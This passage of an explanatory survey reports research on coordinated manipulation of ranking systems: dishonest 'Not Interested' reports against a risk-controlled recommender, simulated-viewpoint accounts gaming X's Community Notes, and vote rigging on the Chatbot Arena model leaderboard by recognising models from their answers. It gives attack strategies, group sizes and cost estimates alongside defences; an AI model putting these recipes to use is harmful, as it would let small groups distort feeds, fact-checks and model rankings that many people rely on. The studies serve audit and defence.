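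The playlist experiment does not show that the fans meet the three conditions. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner calculated the effect on accuracy twice, first assuming that the promoted song was irrelevant to everyone who received it, then that it was relevant to all of them. Accuracy improved significantly under the second assumption. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether the song reaches people who would have liked it but would not otherwise have found it, and the two placement rules do not select for those people. The question becomes harder if every artist's fans adopt the same rules, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave open what listeners would then hear.

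## Coordinated use of the "Not Interested" button

Many apps have a "Not Interested" button that lets people turn down a recommendation. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recommender that uses this feedback to put a formal limit on unwanted content. In 2026, De Toni and colleagues tested what happens to this recommender when a group presses the button dishonestly. They describe the test as an audit to carry out before any platform adopts the design, and they point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation.

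### How the filter sets its threshold

The recommender uses two models. One predicts the chance that a user will report a video, and the other ranks videos by relevance. Before the list reaches the user, a filter removes videos with too high a predicted chance of a report. It keeps video i for user u only if

1 − r(i, u) ≥ λ

where r is the predicted chance of a report and λ is the threshold. At λ = 0.9, for example, the filter removes every video with a predicted chance above 10%. A higher λ makes the filter stricter. To fill the gaps, the system can repeat videos that the user has already watched and did not report.

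The predictions may be wrong, so the platform checks them against real reports before settling on a threshold. It does this with conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for prediction models in general. The platform sets aside some past data as a calibration set, tries different thresholds on it, and picks

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which [n/(n+1)] · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

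Here λ̂ is the chosen threshold and n is the number of recommendation lists in the calibration set. R̂(λ) is the average share of reported videos in those lists after filtering at λ. The target α is the highest average share of unwanted videos that the platform will accept. The term 1/(n+1) is a safety margin, equivalent to adding one imaginary list in which every video is unwanted. If no threshold meets the condition, the platform uses the strictest one.

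The method guarantees that the average share of unwanted videos in a new list will be at most α, even if the predictions are poor, though individual users may see more. The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, new users must be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, which roughly means that they come from the same population. Second, a stricter threshold must never increase the share of unwanted videos. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) states that the guarantee "can fail arbitrarily badly" without this second condition.

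### Why a few reporters matter

Honest reports are rare. De Toni and colleagues examined data on about 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, over one month in 2022. Only about 29% of users had clicked either "Do not recommend" or "Report". Among those who had, 60% did so on fewer than one video in 1,000, and 96% on fewer than one in 100. The introduction to the 2026 paper gives an average rate of 0.002%, but its appendix uses a probability of about 0.002, or 0.2%, which fits these counts much better.

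Suppose the calibration set contains 4,000 users, each with a list of 20 videos. Honest users report 0.2% of the videos in their lists, while a coordinated group of 40 users, 1% of the total, reports half of theirs. The 3,960 honest users supply about 158 reports and the group supplies 400. The measured risk rises from 0.002 to about 0.007, and the group accounts for more than 70% of it.

Suppose the platform wants to cut unwanted content by a quarter, from 0.002 to 0.0015. After the safety margin, this allows about 100 reported videos across all the lists. Without the group, the filter would have to cut the number of reported videos from 160 to 100. With the group, it starts from 558, and removing every video that honest users dislike would still leave 400. The filter must therefore keep tightening until it has removed most of the group's reported videos too. Because the same threshold applies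 to everyone, tightening it also removes other videos from everyone's lists.

People who often report in good faith have a similar effect. In 2025 tests by De Toni and colleagues, these users had a disproportionate influence on the threshold, and people who rarely reported anything could have had the same protection with fewer changes to their lists.

### The experiment on Kuaishou data

In the 2026 test, De Toni and colleagues simulated groups of about four to 40 users, or 0.1% to 1% of the calibration set. They changed only which videos these users had reported and then recalculated the threshold. They did not change the recommender, whereas Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained theirs on the altered playlists.

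A group has the most influence if it reports videos with low predicted risk, because these stay in its members' lists until the filter becomes very strict. De Toni and colleagues therefore tested a group that reported the videos with the lowest predicted risk. Real users can't normally see these predictions, so this is a worst case, although the researchers think outsiders might be able to estimate them. Other groups reported the most-liked videos, the highest-ranked ones, all videos in one category, or videos chosen at random.

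The worst-case group's measured risk stayed highest as the filter tightened. Reporting a whole category could be about as effective, but took roughly 100 times as many reports. Choosing videos by likes or rank usually did little better than choosing at random. Likes may be a poor guide to risk on Kuaishou, and the model doesn't necessarily rate highly ranked videos as safe.

The study measured recommendation quality for everyone else with nDCG, the ranking accuracy measure from the playlist experiment. In its simplest form, each relevant video in position p contributes 1/log₂(p + 1), and the total is divided by the total for the best possible ordering. If only one video is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is missing. The study also measured recall, the share of all relevant videos that appear in the top 20.

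Forty users who each reported at most 1% of the videos they saw lowered nDCG by up to 20%. The paper's formula subtracts one score from the other without dividing by the original score, so the 20% appears to mean a drop of 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the score had started at 0.5, that would be a relative loss of 40%.

Groups without access to the predictions did much less damage. When about eight users each reported 10% of their videos, nDCG fell by roughly 0.10 if they chose the videos with the lowest predicted risk, but by only 0.02 if they chose the most-liked ones. Recall fell by 0.60 and 0.10, respectively. With less reporting, the methods that relied on visible information had little appreciable effect. The 20% loss comes from the strategy that needs hidden information, although the paper's abstract mentions it alongside "simple, realistic attack strategies".

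Forty people make up 1% of this calibration set, but 1% of Kuaishou's more than 300 million daily users would be over three million people. If a platform calibrated its filter on a random sample of all users, the sample would probably include none of a group of 40. The group's share would be larger if the platform sampled only people who use the button, as the researchers did by limiting their data to users who had reported something.

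### Why the group could not choose its victim

A group might want to suppress one creator or topic instead of making the whole feed worse. De Toni and colleagues tested this by having one group report every video in a chosen category while another reported the same number of videos at random. The category lost about the same amount of exposure in both cases when the groups made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the calibration set.

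This follows from the rule for setting the threshold, which depends on how many videos in each list were reported, not which ones. Reports on cooking videos and football videos raise the same threshold. The filter then removes whatever the model rates as risky.

Some categories can still suffer more than others. In a test without attackers, the researchers compared two categories that users reported at the same rate, about 0.2%. When the target was to halve unwanted content, one category lost nearly 30% of its exposure while the other changed little, because the model had given them different risk scores. A group could therefore harm a category that the model already overrates as risky without reporting any videos from it.

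The result also depends on the risk model staying fixed. A live platform would probably retrain the model on new reports. Many reports on one category could then train the model to rate that category's videos as risky, which is ordinary feedback poisoning. The experiment shows that a group cannot select its target through the threshold alone, but it did not test whether a group could do so through retraining, which would be slower.

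### Why the safety guarantee survives

The group's reports make the filter stricter, so other users see less unwanted content than the platform promised. De Toni and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the average share of unwanted videos for honest users:

α − [K/(n+1)] · r_adv

or zero if this is negative. K is the number of group members in the calibration set, and r_adv is the average share of reported videos in their lists at the chosen threshold. In the example above, the group would use up 0.005 if half of each member's list remained reported, which is more than the whole target of 0.0015. The filter has to tighten until the group's share falls, and this leaves very little room for videos that honest users would report.

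The guarantee covers only unwanted videos, so a list of old favourites can satisfy it. The worst case came close to this, with up to 80% of the recommended videos being ones the user had already seen. A user looking for something new would get little use from these recommendations, even though the filter was meeting its target.

The formula needs a small correction because its proof divides the honest users' reports by the total number of users, including the group, which slightly understates the honest average. With 40 members among 4,000 users, the difference is only about 1%, but it would be much larger if a platform's calibration set contained many fake accounts that never reported anything. If half the accounts were like this, honest users could see up to twice the target share of unwanted videos. A large enough group could therefore weaken the guarantee by reporting too little, though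 not by reporting too much.

Another problem is that some people press "Not Interested" because they are tired of seeing the same videos. De Toni and colleagues warn that this could start a loop in which reports tighten the filter, the tighter filter leads to more repeats, and the repeats lead to more reports. Such a loop could also break the assumption that a stricter threshold never increases unwanted content. De Toni and colleagues' 2025 experiments already showed a sign of this. The system missed its targets when it could repeat any unreported video, but met them when it repeated only videos that the user had spent some time watching.

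### A threshold for each user

De Toni and colleagues propose calculating a separate threshold for each user from that user's own history. The rule stays the same, but n and R̂ refer only to that user's data. A coordinated group can then tighten only its own members' filters. This is an extreme form of input diversity limit, because each account's reports have no weight in setting other users' thresholds.

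Under the worst-case attack by a group of 1%, personal thresholds raised nDCG by up to about 0.3 and recall by up to about 0.4 compared with shared thresholds, and cut the number of repeated videos by about 99%. On average, the filter needed to remove or replace only about 1.5 of the 20 videos in each list. Both types of threshold met their targets for unwanted content.

Some of this improvement may not come from stopping the attack, because personal thresholds also protect people who rarely report anything from the influence of honest users who report a lot. The comparison covers only systems under attack, so it doesn't separate the two benefits.

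The main drawback is for users with little history. The safety margin of 1/(n+1) is tiny for a pool of 4,000 lists, but large for one person's records. To meet the target of 0.0015, a user would need at least 666 calibration records, even if none contained a report. With fewer, no threshold could satisfy the rule, and the user would get the strictest filter. In 2025, De Toni and colleagues suggested using personal thresholds only for users with enough interactions.

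The Kuaishou data may not meet that condition. The 2025 experiments used about three million interactions from 5,657 users and set aside at most 15% for calibration, which is at most about 80 per user. With 80 records, the margin is 1.2%, around six times the typical rate of unwanted videos. Taken literally, the rule would give such a user the strictest filter for any target below 1.2%. That is hard to reconcile with the reported result that only 1.5 videos per list needed to change, so the 2026 experiment may have used looser targets or applied the rule differently.

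People who never press the button have a measured risk of zero at every threshold, so with enough viewing records, the rule chooses the weakest filter for them. They lose the protection that other people's honest reports gave them under the shared threshold. This could affect the roughly 71% of sampled Kuaishou users who reported nothing during the month.

For new users, De Toni and colleagues suggest starting with a preset risk tolerance and adjusting it as feedback arrives, or borrowing one from friends or people with similar behaviour. Borrowing would help with the shortage of data, but it would again let some users' reports affect other people's filters, so fake accounts that imitate a new user's behaviour might regain some influence.

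Even with fully personal thresholds, users still share one risk model. If the platform later trains that model on everyone's reports, a group could still change the predictions that each personal filter uses. The researchers tested both kinds of threshold only on recorded data from Kuaishou. A 2026 journal notice, *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations*, describes further tests of the risk-controlling recommender on music-streaming data, with dislikes in place of the "Not Interested" button. Those tests measure how well it reduces unwanted recommendations, so the evidence on coordinated reporting still comes from one platform.

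## Raters who simulate agreement in Community Notes

In Community Notes, contributors on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". A recommender can filter content differently for each user, but a note must appear for everyone or for no one, so Community Notes has to combine the ratings of many people, some with a stake in the outcome, into one decision. X displays a note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful, which prevents a large one-sided group from getting it displayed by votes alone. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small group could get around this rule by making its accounts look like those of people who usually disagree.

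This approach is generally called bridging-based ranking. When Twitter made such notes visible to everyone in the US in 2022, it contrasted the method with engagement-based ranking, which can spread divisive content further. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), the company initially built its own system on X's open-source algorithm, so a weakness in X's scoring could also affect Meta's platforms.

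### How a note gets its score

The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, which starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a small fraction of the notes. The algorithm looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that together reproduce the ratings in the filled cells. "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

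r̂(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The global mean μ is the same for every rater-note pair. The rater intercept i_u is higher for people who approve of most notes. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n are single numbers representing the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from which raters tend to agree with each other, without any left or right labels, and the main division usually follows political orientation.

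The note intercept i_n measures the approval that rater leniency and shared viewpoints don't explain. X shows a note only if this number exceeds about 0.40 and the note doesn't lean too far to either side. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the allowed lean as a factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) lists a penalty weight of 0.15 for the intercepts and 0.03 for the factors. Because the intercept penalty is larger, the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint where possible and raises a note's own score mainly for approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

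If the raters' numbers are known, scoring one note means fitting a straight line. The horizontal axis is each rater's factor, and the vertical axis is the rating minus a baseline of 0.17, roughly the global mean in X's data. The slope of the line is the note's factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the note's intercept. The example below ignores the penalties and assumes that no rater is unusually lenient or harsh.

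| Ratings of the note | Average at −0.5, minus 0.17 | Average at +0.5, minus 0.17 | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at −0.5 approve, two at +0.5 reject | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| A hundred at −0.5 approve, two at +0.5 reject | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Ten at −0.5 approve, two at +0.5 reject and two approve | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

With only two positions, the best-fitting line runs through the average rating at each, and its intercept, the height at zero, is halfway between those averages. Ninety more approvals from the first side don't move the line, because the average there is already at its maximum. Two approving accounts on the other side raise the intercept from 0.33 to 0.58, above the 0.40 threshold. X still wouldn't display this note, because the note's factor of −0.5 is just outside the permitted range and the live system also requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each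 side.

The penalties make this harder for a note with few ratings. Selvam and colleagues explain that X scales the penalties to the average number of ratings per note, which was about 69 in their data. With them, the same note would start at about 0.24 and need four approving accounts on the other side to pass 0.40. Extra approval from the first side would raise the score slightly, but never to 0.40.

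### Viewpoints built from rating histories

X calculates a contributor's viewpoint from the account's past ratings, not from stated politics, and whoever controls the account chooses those ratings. The rule that raters with different viewpoints must agree therefore only requires agreement between accounts with different rating histories, and one person could control all of those accounts.

Selvam and colleagues tested this with X's published data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They added 100 simulated accounts, each with an assigned viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Each account rated 100 randomly chosen notes roughly as a person with that viewpoint would. When the researchers reran the matrix factorisation, the accounts had viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4. Most real raters fall between −0.5 and 0.5, though a few reach −1 or 1.

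Coordinated accounts that appear to belong to opposing camps can approve the same note, and the algorithm treats their support as agreement between those camps. Unlike the fake accounts in a shilling attack, which imitate their target audience, these accounts have to appear different from each other.

The researchers measured how easily this could change a decision by estimating the smallest number of extra ratings that would push a note past the 0.40 threshold. Their procedure adds whichever rating raises the score most, recalculates the note's numbers and repeats. They applied it to notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table shows the share of notes that could pass the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings.

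| Starting score of the notes | Using viewpoints the simulation reached | Using the full range of real viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05, X's "Not Helpful" cut-off | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13, the lowest quarter | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24, the lower half | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40, all notes short of display | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes that the accounts could take up any viewpoint found among real raters. For viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. Small errors in an account's position made little difference. When the researchers moved each account randomly by up to 0.15, 99% of notes needed at most one more rating.

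The abstract also calls these "lower quality notes", but the scores come from the algorithm that the researchers were testing, and nobody independently checked whether the notes were accurate. Coordinated raters could not raise the notes with the worst scores above the threshold. The easiest notes to raise were just below it and already had fairly broad support, and some of them may have deserved to appear.

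Selvam and colleagues estimate that moving one note costs $30.50: $3 for a month of phone service for each of ten accounts, since X requires a verified phone number, and 5 cents of labour for each of ten ratings. The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating histories. At the same rate of pay, 100 earlier ratings by each account would add $50, unless software did the work. The estimate also covers only one month of phone service, although accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate. But a group could spread its costs by using the same accounts on many notes. Defeating the core algorithm alone would thus cost between tens and a few hundred dollars per note.

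### How a rejection can raise the score

Because the score comes from a fitted line, a rating can also move it in the opposite direction to the one the rater intends. Suppose everyone who has rated a note so far is close to −0.5 and approves of it. A new rater at −1, further out on the same side, marks it "Not Helpful". The line now rises steeply from the low rating at −1 to the high ratings at −0.5. Extended to zero, it is higher there than before, so the note's score increases.

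A rejection can sometimes raise a note's score. If people dislike a note more the further they are to one side, it is somewhat reasonable to infer that people on the other side might like it, but nobody on the other side has rated it. Selvam and colleagues show that a rejection can raise the score only if the existing raters are tightly clustered and the new rater is further out in the same direction. They expect rejecting a note to be the best way to raise its score only in rare cases, and they regard the effect as a flaw.

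X's live system would display the note in this example only if it received four "Helpful" ratings from the other side. A group could still combine such a rejection with simulated support from the other side.

### Checks in the live system

Selvam and colleagues ran everything offline and did not manipulate any notes on X. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at the AI company xAI, and the lead author previously interned on the same team. They know the system well but have an interest in how its defences appear. Their measured results cover the core scoring algorithm without the safeguards X adds.

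X looks for accounts with unusually similar rating patterns, and can drop their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires more ratings for a note that then falls short. Both safeguards should work better against a group that uses its accounts repeatedly. The requirement for four "Helpful" ratings from each side adds little protection against this attack, because the group's accounts have already acquired viewpoints on both sides.

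As a result of the study, X deployed a further check, population sample filtering, which depends on how a contributor came to rate a note. Some contributors find notes while using the app, and a group can send its members to a particular note. X also asks contributors for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" tab. X's documentation page *Needs Your Help ranking* describes the tab as ten posts whose notes need more ratings, chosen to attract raters with diverse perspectives.

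The filter recalculates the note's score using only the ratings that X asked for. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't display the note. For example, a note might score 0.45 from all its ratings but only 0.20 from the requested ones, which would suggest that much of its support came from people who had sought it out. A group can't choose which notes X asks its members to rate. People can still rate notes without being asked, so the filter doesn't reduce the total number of ratings.

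Selvam and colleagues calculate that this could make manipulation a hundred times as expensive. If, for example, X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample, and the cost would rise from $30.50 to about $3,000. This estimate comes from a cost formula, not from a test of the filter, and assumes that every further account costs the same as the first. The real increase also depends on how far the two scores can differ before X blocks a note. A strict limit would stop more manipulation, but it would also block more good notes by chance when there are few solicited ratings to compare.

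### The wait before a note appears

Under rules introduced on 3 March 2025, X also makes every note that meets the "Helpful" standard spend at least another 30 minutes collecting ratings before it gets that status. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that the note will later lose the status. During this stabilisation period, X shows the note as a preview to attract more raters. Previously, only doubtful notes had to wait, and only for 30 minutes.

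On 18 March, X changed the longer wait so that it ends early if the prediction improves. It also gave the model information about bursts of ratings and other notes on the same post. The model can only delay a note, and matrix factorisation still determines whether the note appears.

X says the wait is meant to reduce the number of notes that appear briefly and then vanish. Its documentation doesn't include a figure for how much the wait has helped, but it does limit the model to delaying at most 60% of the notes that eventually settle as "Helpful", up from 25% before March 2025.

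Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their "Helpful" status and disappeared. These data predate the minimum wait, so they can't show whether it works. Truong and colleagues cite figures in which the share of notes rated "Helpful" fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, but most of that period also came before the wait, and other causes could explain the fall.

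Chuai and colleagues also examined why notes disappeared. Ratings rose sharply after notes were displayed, with contributors who shared the author's viewpoint becoming more supportive and those with opposing viewpoints becoming more negative. The opponents' negative ratings appear to have contributed substantially to the removals. A wait before display can't fully reproduce this reaction, because the display itself causes part of it. The preview may lead some of the later raters to rate earlier.

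The wait matters to a coordinated group only if other people rate the note during it. Ten approving accounts count for as much after 30 minutes as at the start, so if hardly anyone else rates the note, its score will hardly change. Selvam and colleagues suggest that honest raters could correct a manipulated note after it is displayed, since visible notes attract more ratings. The 30.2% figure shows that later ratings often remove notes, but it doesn't show that most of the removed notes were bad.

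### Voting helpful notes down

A group can also use the same calculation in reverse to keep a good note from appearing. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could take many displayed notes back below 0.40 in the core algorithm. X makes this a little harder by requiring some notes to fall below 0.39 before it hides them. Another safeguard could make suppressing a note easier, because X raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 when many raters attach negative tags to a note, such as a complaint about unreliable sources.

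Truong and colleagues studied a broader form of suppression. They generated 1.84 million ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters and ran X's open-source algorithm on them. The number of ratings varied from rater to rater as it does on X. Because they set the true helpfulness of every note, they could count the helpful notes that the algorithm failed to publish.

Even without manipulation, the Community Notes algorithm left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished in a test where all raters were honest and neither raters nor notes were polarised. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, only 1.3% went unpublished. The tests differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that much of the problem comes from having too few ratings per note.

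The researchers then made some raters reject notes they recognized as helpful. When about 12% of raters rejected every helpful note, the algorithm stopped publishing any helpful notes. A group that rejected only notes leaning to one side had to include about 20% of raters to suppress all the helpful notes on that side. The algorithm then published around 1% of the targeted notes, down from around 20%, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected.

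To catch such raters, X's algorithm ignores people whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter removed most of the dishonest raters until there were enough of them to change the decisions. Their ratings then matched the outcomes, so they passed the filter. The attack was easier when honest raters were divided. A coordinated group needed between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the helpful notes it targeted, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mainly rated notes from one side.

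These percentages describe far larger groups than Selvam's ten accounts. X's June 2025 data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% to 20% would be roughly 58,000 to 231,000 people. The group sizes differ because Truong and colleagues modelled a group trying to suppress a whole class of notes, while Selvam and colleagues concentrated every added rating on one note. The percentages also depend on the simulation's use of a single number to represent each rater's viewpoint, as in X's own model.

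Some groups ask their followers to vote notes down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy received "Helpful" status within about three hours. The person who made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost its status about a day later. The journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. They didn't establish that the appeal caused the removal, and nearly a third of displayed notes in the earlier data disappeared anyway. The participants may also have been real people with sincere objections, in which case a search for fake accounts would find nothing.

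### Resistance against speed and openness

X could make manipulation harder by raising the threshold or requiring more ratings, but then fewer good notes would appear, and they would take longer to appear. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that, in data from September 2025 to March 2026, the vast majority of notes already received too few ratings for a decision either way. In the same data, 8.9% of human-written notes and 18.0% of AI-written ones were displayed.

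Speed matters because most people see a post in its first hours. *The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% of the sampled claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. Another 30 minutes adds little to a delay that long, but for a note that gathers support within an hour or two, a three-hour wait could cover much of the time when it would do the most good.

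Population sample filtering seems better, since it leaves the number of ratings unchanged and makes a group pay for accounts that X may never ask to rate a note. Stricter identity checks would also make each account more expensive but would exclude some honest contributors. Another option is to describe viewpoints with more than one number, so that an account would have to look different in several ways. Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then reward agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style, and show notes that had not won agreement across any political divide.

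X publishes the Community Notes code, and the rating data with a 48-hour delay, so anyone can reconstruct the viewpoints that the algorithm has assigned. This makes simulated agreement easier to plan, but it also helps researchers find weaknesses. Selvam's and Truong's studies both relied on the published code and data, and Selvam's led X to add a defence. Truong and colleagues noted in 2025 that neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to its data or algorithm, so outsiders could not run the same tests on those systems.

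## Vote rigging on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. It opened in May 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Companies use its rankings to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Community Notes guards against one-sided voting by looking at who agrees with whom, whereas Arena relies partly on hiding the models' identities until people have voted. In 2025, two research teams showed that voters can often identify the models from their answers.

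### From votes to ranks

A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models without naming them. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking.

The site first used the Elo system from chess, which changes only the two competitors' scores after each contest. It later switched to Bradley–Terry scores, fitted to all the votes at once, because they give better statistical estimates. With this method, a vote between two models can also change a third model's position.

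Suppose model B has won 52 of its 100 contests with model A, and model T has won 51 of its 100. No contest has paired B with T. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to zero, which makes B's score ln(52/48) and T's ln(51/49). Now five more people vote for A over B.

| | A against B | T against A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of T | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
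| Before | 48–52 | 49 losses, 51 wins for T | 0 | 0.080 | 0.040 | B, T, A |
| After five votes for A | 53–52 | unchanged | 0 | −0.019 | 0.040 | T, A, B |

T rises from second to first without being in any new contest. Its lead over B is its lead over A plus A's lead over B, so votes for A against B also raise T relative to B. On the real leaderboard, B and T would probably have been compared directly many times, and those results would reduce the effect.

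### Voting in every contest

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could gain from this indirect influence. Its offline experiments used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, with a tenth of the votes set aside to represent other people voting during an attack.

The simplest attacker votes dishonestly only when the target model appears. With more than 190 models on the site at the time, that would happen in about 1% of contests. Alternatively, the attacker can identify both models in every contest and choose the result that most helps the target overtake the model directly above it. The table compares the two approaches for six target models, whose average starting rank was 92nd. The figures are for an attacker who always recognises the models, with nobody else voting.

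| Contests the attacker sees | Places gained, voting for the target only | Places gained, voting in every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | up to 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | up to 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | up to 13 | up to 22 |

Min and colleagues also ran a test in which the target never appeared in the new contests. After 20,000 contests, votes on the other models had still raised the target by five or six places.

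According to the paper's abstract, "hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's rank, but the smallest number of votes in its tables is 5,000. Those votes produced a gain of five places, or about 1,000 votes per place. A few hundred votes might be enough when two models have nearly equal scores, but the tables don't show that this is typical.

The size of the gain also depends on the target. For 22 other models, many of them near the top, the average gain was only about two places, compared with about one for the simpler approach. One version of the attack lifted a GPT-4 model from 12th to fifth, while another left it in 12th. A small Llama model stayed in 40th place under every attack. A model can gain more places when the models just above it have similar scores.

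Mistakes in recognising models reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When the attacker failed to identify the models in half of the contests, 20,000 votes still gained four to six places. Adding up to 100,000 votes from other people reduced the gain by about one place on average. Those votes came from the same historical record, so they mostly reinforced the existing ranking and were not targeted at the false votes.

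A smaller simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, used a classifier that Min and colleagues had trained to recognise models from their answers. The classifier identified the correct model about 79% of the time. The attack raised the target by about five places on average if the attacker had the past votes, and by about three with only the public scores. Voting only for the target raised it by fewer than two places, even with perfect recognition.

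### Recognising a model, then voting

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to study the simpler attack in more detail in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The attacker first decides whether either answer comes from the target model. If one does, the attacker votes for or against it, and otherwise normally doesn't vote.

An attacker can recognise a model's answers without access to the site's internal records. The researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. With suitable prompts, the classifiers distinguished the target model from other models with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22. Guessing would have been right half the time, and answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy. Models differ in vocabulary and phrasing, and a company would find its own model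 even easier to recognise because it can keep a record of everything the model writes.

The attacker has to do more work than the number of votes indicates, because they also have to go through all the contests in which the target doesn't appear.

| Change in the simulated ranking | Dishonest votes | Contests seen |
|---|---|---|
| From 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| From 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |
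| From fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| From fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Low-ranked models are easier to move, partly because they have fewer honest votes. Moving a model up 50 places from the bottom took fewer than half as many votes as moving one from fifth place to first. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place requires fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight one-place moves they list for the top five models required more. One took 1,236, and the other, which pushed a model down from third to fourth, took 3,125.

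The two papers count votes differently, which may make these figures look much lower than those of Min and colleagues. Min's team counts every contest the attacker sees as a vote, even if the attacker abstains. By that measure, the 126 votes in the first row become 10,000. The comparison supports voting in every contest as more efficient, although that approach requires the attacker to recognise many models instead of one.

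Huang and colleagues estimate that building the recogniser costs at most $440, the price of collecting 50 answers from each of 30 models to each of 200 prompts (about $2.20 per prompt). Without any defences, a single account could cast all the votes, so the remaining costs would be small. The researchers use this estimate as a baseline and note that Arena has always had some defences, including bot detection.

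### Making accounts and votes more expensive

With defences in place, the cost of an attack is

cost = (N/m) × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of actions needed, m is the number allowed per account, and N/m is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. The other terms are the costs of one account, one action and the recogniser. A platform can raise the total by making accounts harder to obtain, limiting their use or making each action more expensive.

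**Authentication** ties an account to something like an email address or phone number. Most honest people already have these, so the requirement puts little or no burden on them. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they no longer feel anonymous, which could change the prompts and votes that Arena collects. They didn't measure this effect.

**Rate limits** make authentication more useful by forcing an attacker to obtain many accounts. In the voting data, 477,322 people cast about 1.67 million votes, an average of 3.5 each. If Arena allowed only four contests per account, the 18,000 contests needed to move a model from fifth to fourth would require 4,500 accounts. The accounts would cost $13,500 at $3 each, the price Selvam and colleagues assumed for a month of phone service. Such a low limit would also shut out Arena's most active honest voters. Huang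 and colleagues suggest basing the limit on normal use, for example the median, but a limit at the median would still restrict up to half of honest users. Arena currently tells visitors that they can submit unlimited prompts and votes.

Requiring a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated programs, would make each vote slightly more expensive for an attacker and slightly slower for everyone else. Arena could also reject repeated prompts or give them less weight. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then have to spend another $2.20 on recognition for each new prompt, or $39,600 for 18,000 contests. This assumes that a recogniser works only on the prompts it was trained on, but Min and colleagues found that theirs also worked on new ones. In a test on answers from the actual site, it recognised between 22 and 30 out of 30 for each of three models. A rule against repeated prompts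 could therefore cost an attacker much less than Huang and colleagues estimate.

### Looking for suspicious votes

A platform can also flag users whose votes would be improbable for an honest person. Huang and colleagues calculate the probability that an honest user would cast the same series of votes, and flag the user if it falls below a cut-off. Their cut-off would wrongly flag about 1% of honest users. The test identified attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those votes.

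The researchers proposed catching attackers by publishing slightly inaccurate scores. Anyone who used these scores to imitate honest voters would also copy the errors. Larger errors made attackers easier to detect, but they also put more models in the wrong order for every reader of the leaderboard.

Min and colleagues tested two other defences. The first temporarily stopped counting votes from users who had made the same choice many times in a row. Even with the limit set at 100 identical choices, it removed 80% of the gain from one version of the simpler attack. It would probably affect few honest users, but attackers can change the habit it targets.

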